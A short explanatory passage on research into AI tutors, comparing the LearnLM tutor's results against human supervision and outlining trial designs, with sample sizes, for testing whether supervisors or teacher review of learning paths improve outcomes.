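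Safeguards of this kind differ from supervision because a designer can instruct a chatbot to give hints and withhold answers, and the instruction applies to every chat without anyone watching. The difference between good and bad results may therefore reflect the tutors' design more than human supervision. Comparing LearnLM's 66.2% with a result from another trial wouldn't show which mattered more, because the students, topics, models and tests also differ.

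A direct comparison would give some students LearnLM with a supervisor and others the same model without one. It would need about 1,200 sessions in each group, over three times as many as the Eedi trial had, to have the customary 80% chance of detecting a 5.5-point difference on the next-topic question. It would need more if sessions with the same student tend to have similar results. Such a trial is easier to justify ethically than it was in 2025 because the tutors counted few errors, and a supervisor could still read the unsupervised chats afterwards.

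Testing oversight of learning paths would take longer. Researchers could randomly assign classes so that some teachers review a month of each student's work and can change the software's estimate or the mix of tasks, while others use the software as it is. The final test would have to include the kinds of problems the software had stopped giving students, and a person would have to mark it.
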